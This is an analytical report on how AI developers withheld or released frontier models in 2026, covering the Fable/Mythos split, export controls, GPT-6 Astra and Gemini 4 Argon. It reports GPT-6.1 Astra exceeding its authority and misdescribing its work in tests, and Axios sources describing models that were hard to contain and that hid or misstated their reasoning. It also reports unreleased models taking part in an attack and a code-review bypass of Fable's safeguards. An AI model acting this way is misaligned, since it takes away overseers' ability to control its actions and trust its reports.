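| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped the planned October release | Exceeded its authority in tests |
| Late September | GPT-6.1 Sol | Sold | – |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Testers and partners first, paying users from 13 October | More testing, and a head start for cyber defenders |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable for everyone, Mythos for verified organisations | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology |
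| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Sold to paying users the same day | Stronger safeguards than for GPT-6.1 Astra |
| September to November | OpenAI's and Anthropic's mathematics models | Published results but kept the models | Insiders cite safety |

Almost every reason in the last column concerns safety or security. A company that wanted to keep a model from its competitors would probably give the same reason, so the terms of each release are often better evidence of the developer's motive than its explanation is.

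### Mythos and Fable

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. They could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. These are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

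When Fable receives a request that looks related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. In early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. Anthropic could therefore sell nearly everything the model did while withholding the abilities that worried it most. But the restrictions affected some customers more than others, and a drug company might find most of its work blocked.

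Safety concerns appear to have delayed the general release by about two months, and the pressure to sell appears to have ended the delay. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even with overly broad safeguards. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Eight days before the launch, it announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing.

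A compute shortage could also explain part of the delay. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as its successors, and Anthropic doubted that it could serve everyone who wanted Fable. It planned to include Fable in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity. Anthropic is less likely to have delayed the release to charge its partners a premium, since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had the same price.

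Anthropic aimed one restriction more directly at AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had secretly limited the model's usefulness for such work. It reversed the policy within about a day of the launch, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". This is the year's clearest case of a developer selling a model while withholding its help with building better ones. The reversal suggests that Anthropic cared more about its customers' trust than about the limits, or at least that it couldn't defend limits it had hidden from them.

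Anthropic kept the division between Fable and Mythos for the rest of the year. In September, it offered Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only through its trusted access programmes (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026). CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* describes the same arrangement for version 5.2 in November, at a lower price.

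The blocks became more precise. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* adds that the company had introduced its strongest protections yet against distillation. If both claims are right, Anthropic was making the model more useful to ordinary customers while making it harder for rivals to copy.

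### Why Fable 5 went offline

The US Commerce Department put Fable 5 under export controls three days after it went on sale. Export controls require a company to get a licence before supplying sensitive technology to foreigners, and can apply even to foreigners inside the United States. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that the department imposed the controls in a private letter.

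The order applied to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models on sale.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

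Anthropic argued that this was routine defensive work. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that all eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute over whether it could sell that product. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders have only Anthropic's technical case.

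On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company had also promised to give officials earlier access to new models, share information about safeguards and set aside compute for government research.

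An older dispute makes the government's motives harder to judge. In March, after contract talks with the Pentagon failed, the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government generally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge later paused the designation, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Hostility towards the company could have made officials quicker to act.

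But the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit the release of its next model. On 26 June, Altman said GPT-5.6 Sol would go first to partners approved by the administration. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI gave the authorities details of those partners. OpenAI complied but warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

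For the last few days of June, neither company had its newest model on general sale. The government had briefly and unintentionally made both companies hold back at the same time, which developers in the release game struggle to do themselves.

The 18-day shutdown probably did little to help anyone build a better model, because it was short compared with a lag of about four months and rivals can't distil a model that is offline. It may have sent some customers to Chinese open-source developers, and NDTV Profit also mentions critics who thought it gave those developers valuable time.

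The order could still affect later releases. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Whether export law can regulate access to a model is unsettled. A developer that fears another sudden order has a reason to show officials its models early, and perhaps to start with a restricted release.

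### OpenAI shelves one Astra and sells the next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. The news agency AFP reported that the rollout began on 3 September with selected customers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to paying users over the following days. Astra was the first model OpenAI had classified as "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level of the company's own scale, and it had done so just before the release. According to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

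As a second safeguard for the public version, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every customer session in which Astra uses tools, such as running programs, "with significant compute cost". That compute could have served more customers, so the company accepted a higher cost per sale in order to sell Astra at all. It seems that OpenAI released the model because of commercial pressure and set the conditions of its release because of safety concerns.

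Later in September, safety concerns seem to have been decisive. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests found problems with safety, alignment and how the model handled its authority, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). OpenAI said it wanted the model to be better at staying within its permitted scope and at telling users what work it had done.

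Commercial interest and safety could both have favoured holding the model back. These faults would also make it a worse product, because a company that lets an AI agent edit its accounts would not want the agent to exceed its instructions and then describe its work inaccurately. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, so another incident involving a newly released model would have been especially damaging.

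OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol in the same few days, so it still had a new model to sell. Seven weeks later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra permanently, but customers waited only two and a half to seven weeks longer for an improved Astra than they would have with an October launch.

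Commercial pressure could explain much of GPT-6.2's timing. OpenAI was still raising money, and it released the model two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the model as a tool for professional work that needs fewer tokens, and the company claimed that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on one test at a fraction of the cost. But OpenAI had also had seven weeks to improve its safeguards, and it resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access.

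OpenAI also sold GPT-6.2, even though it rated the model as useful for AI research that it might have wanted to keep to itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's safety documentation, which describes the model as OpenAI's first external release at the "High" level for AI self-improvement.

### Two weeks at Google, and November's releases

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but gave it only to vetted testers, cyber defenders and government users. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that wider access would follow once the company considered the model robust enough. On 13 October, Google announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), but free users still couldn't use it (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses,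 and paid users*).

Google said that it wanted more confidence in the model and wanted defenders to have it first. Two weeks is not much of a head start. Suppose, purely for illustration, that defenders with a new model find and fix a fifth of their remaining software flaws each month. After t months, the share of flaws still open is

0.8ᵗ

The two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 would let organizations fix 36% of the flaws, and Argon's 13 days would let them fix about 9%. The real rate could be much higher for a company with engineers ready to install fixes, and much lower for a hospital with old equipment.

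Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* reports that thousands of Google employees had access to Argon by the time the company announced it, and that teams of Argon agents had freed over 300 tebibytes of memory in Google's data centres. Google also credited the model with a rise of more than 35% in the code submitted by AI agents inside the company. Google still began selling Argon two weeks after the announcement, initially at half the planned price.

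The low price and quick release suggest that Google was trying to win customers. Some people at the company reportedly feared that Argon would not match its rivals, and a developer without a clear lead gains little by withholding its model. Google was also taking part in a voluntary US government review of advanced models before release, which may have affected the timing.

By November, all three companies were releasing models within days of each other. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on the 17th, and Google added three more Gemini 4 models between the 10th and the 18th. Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its models, launched Qwen4-Max on the 16th without publishing its weights. This fits the economic prediction that developers publish the weights of their weaker models and withhold those of their stronger ones, though it is a single case.

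### How long the public waited

Developers rarely disclose when they finish a model, so most estimates of how long they hold one before release are only upper or lower bounds. The table shows how long each developer had a model before the public could pay to use it. For Mythos Preview, this period ends with the release of Fable 5, because the public never got access to Mythos Preview.

| Model | What the estimate counts from | Time before general release |
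|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI having the model | 6 months |
| o1 (2024) | OpenAI having an early form | At least 10 months |
| o3 (2025) | Announcement | At least 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Use by Anthropic's staff | At least about 12 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | OpenAI's cyber-risk warning of 7 August | At least 27 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Announcement | At least 13 days |
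| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | End of its training data in June | At most a little over 5 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics model (2026) | Announcement of the Navier–Stokes proof | At least 77 days, and still unreleased on 24 November |

The estimate for Fable 5.2 is an upper limit because Anthropic can't have finished training the model before the date its training data ends. Anthropic did use the model before selling it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026), agents running an earlier version had rewritten an important live service in another programming language.

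These figures don't show that waits are getting longer. The waits in 2026 may even have been shorter than those for GPT-4 and o1, but we can't tell from minimum estimates. The longest waits are also the hardest to see, because the table can't include a model that its developer never releases or mentions. Records of outside testing don't fill the gap. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled these records with help from Claude and found that developers often don't disclose how long testers had access.

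Models do come out more often. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 38 days between frontier releases across the major companies in 2023, 14 in 2025 and eight in 2026. But frequent releases are compatible with long waits. If a company releases r models a month and holds each one for t months, the number of unreleased models it has at any time is

r × t

If a company holds each model for three months before release and releases one a month, it always has three in reserve. If it starts releasing two a month with the same wait, it has six in reserve, but customers see only that new models arrive faster.

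When progress is faster, the same wait before release leaves the public further behind, so the gap in ability between unreleased and public models could have grown even if the wait did not. With the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, a three-month wait leaves the public as far behind as a wait of nearly six months did earlier. OpenAI's mathematics model had been unreleased for at least two and a half months by 24 November, which would equal almost five months at the old pace if OpenAI sped up as much as Anthropic.

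### The Axios investigation

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Its investigation drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. Sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

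Employees and outside researchers were debating whether the companies should use future frontier models only internally. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models. Others thought researchers could fix the problems. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Neither company denied having stronger models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's point is a good one, because withholding a model protects the public from customers who would misuse it but does little about a model that escapes its developer's control. Unreleased models took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and internal models often have more permissions than those on sale.

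IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* notes that Axios did not identify the employees its report relies on. Outsiders can't tell how many of the sources had used the models themselves, and people who are alarmed are more likely to talk to a reporter. Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so two dozen sources from inside and outside the two companies are enough to show that a debate exists, but not to show what most staff think.

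The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs are good independent evidence for Axios's report that both companies had stronger models than those on sale. The accounts of models hiding their reasoning have less support, because Axios published no test results. Both companies had released new flagships within the previous 15 days, so any policy of keeping frontier models internal had not yet stopped them from selling very capable ones.

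As a compromise, a developer could let outsiders use a strong model only through products for particular kinds of work. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions business, scientific and mathematical applications. But a developer might also do this for commercial reasons, so if it cites safety, it may not be possible to tell from its choice of products which motive mattered more.

### What the 2025 interviewees got right

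The events of 2026 best fit the mixed answers in Field's interviews, particularly the forecast that companies would sell a weaker model and keep a stronger one. GPT-6.1 was a clear example, since its developer sold Sol but withheld Astra.

The interviewees who expected developers to keep research-capable models internal were partly right, since both OpenAI and Anthropic used models that customers couldn't buy. But the companies also sold models that greatly helped with research, including one that OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement. The interviewees could reasonably reply that today's research assistants still need human direction, and that their forecast was about more capable systems.

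Interviewees had mentioned security less often than competition or limited compute, but in 2026 developers usually gave misuse and control as their reasons. This doesn't prove that competition mattered less, since it is less attractive to admit. Anthropic's hidden limits on AI research suggest that the interviewees had good reason to put competition first.

In June, the US government took two models away from customers and narrowed the release of a third. Some interviewees had expected roughly the reverse, that governments would get models out of a secretive company.

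### Whether capabilities should spread

The main argument for Altman's wish to put the best models "in everyone's hands" is that a very capable model gives power to whoever controls it. If only one company has a system that can find flaws in any software or speed up research, its leaders can decide who benefits. OpenAI itself was still withholding its mathematics model in late November, which shows how hard the ideal is to follow.

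In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if a company builds an extremely capable AI in secret, a small group of insiders will have to judge whether it is safe, without the many outside experts who might notice their mistakes. He also argued that secrecy would concentrate power in the company's leadership and perhaps a few officials. AI Frontiers likewise warns that the most important systems could become invisible to the public and policymakers.

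The Fable 5 launch gives some support to the idea that public release brings more scrutiny. Outsiders found a way round the safeguards within days, even though Anthropic, government testers and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking them beforehand. Outside criticism also ended the limits on AI research almost immediately. But restricted access could have provided some of this scrutiny. For example, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, could have tested the model before the public had it.

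Misuse is the first argument against spread. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 outperformed specialised models on a step in designing viruses that deliver gene therapies, without any training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Wider access reaches more doctors and more criminals. Whether this does more good than harm depends on whether the developer can block the criminals without blocking the doctors, and it can't block anyone if the model's weights spread. Fable 5's safeguards initially blocked most biology and chemistry questions from both groups.

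Kokotajlo's objections concern knowledge of a model more than access to it. Public statements like those Charnock and colleagues propose, combined with outside testing, would address much of his worry about hidden mistakes. They would do less about concentrated power, because the public would know about the model but still could not use it.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes several kinds of openness. He thought that sharing safety techniques and a project's goals was plausibly good in both the short and long run. He considered it riskier to share source code, scientific methods and possibly information about capabilities, because this could narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrives. A leader with rivals close behind may have to skip any safety measure that takes time.

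This is easy to see with numbers. If a developer is L months ahead and safety work would delay it by s months, it can do the work and stay ahead only if

s < L

A developer with a six-month lead can spend two months on safety and still be four months ahead. If its capabilities spread and the lead shrinks to one month, the same work puts it a month behind. But a lead improves safety only if the developer uses it for that, and a developer that keeps its model secret could use the time to pull further ahead instead.

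Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had such similar capabilities in 2026 that keeping a model secret wouldn't have given any of them much time. A company that spends two months on safety risks losing its lead unless its rivals slow down too, even if it sells nothing.
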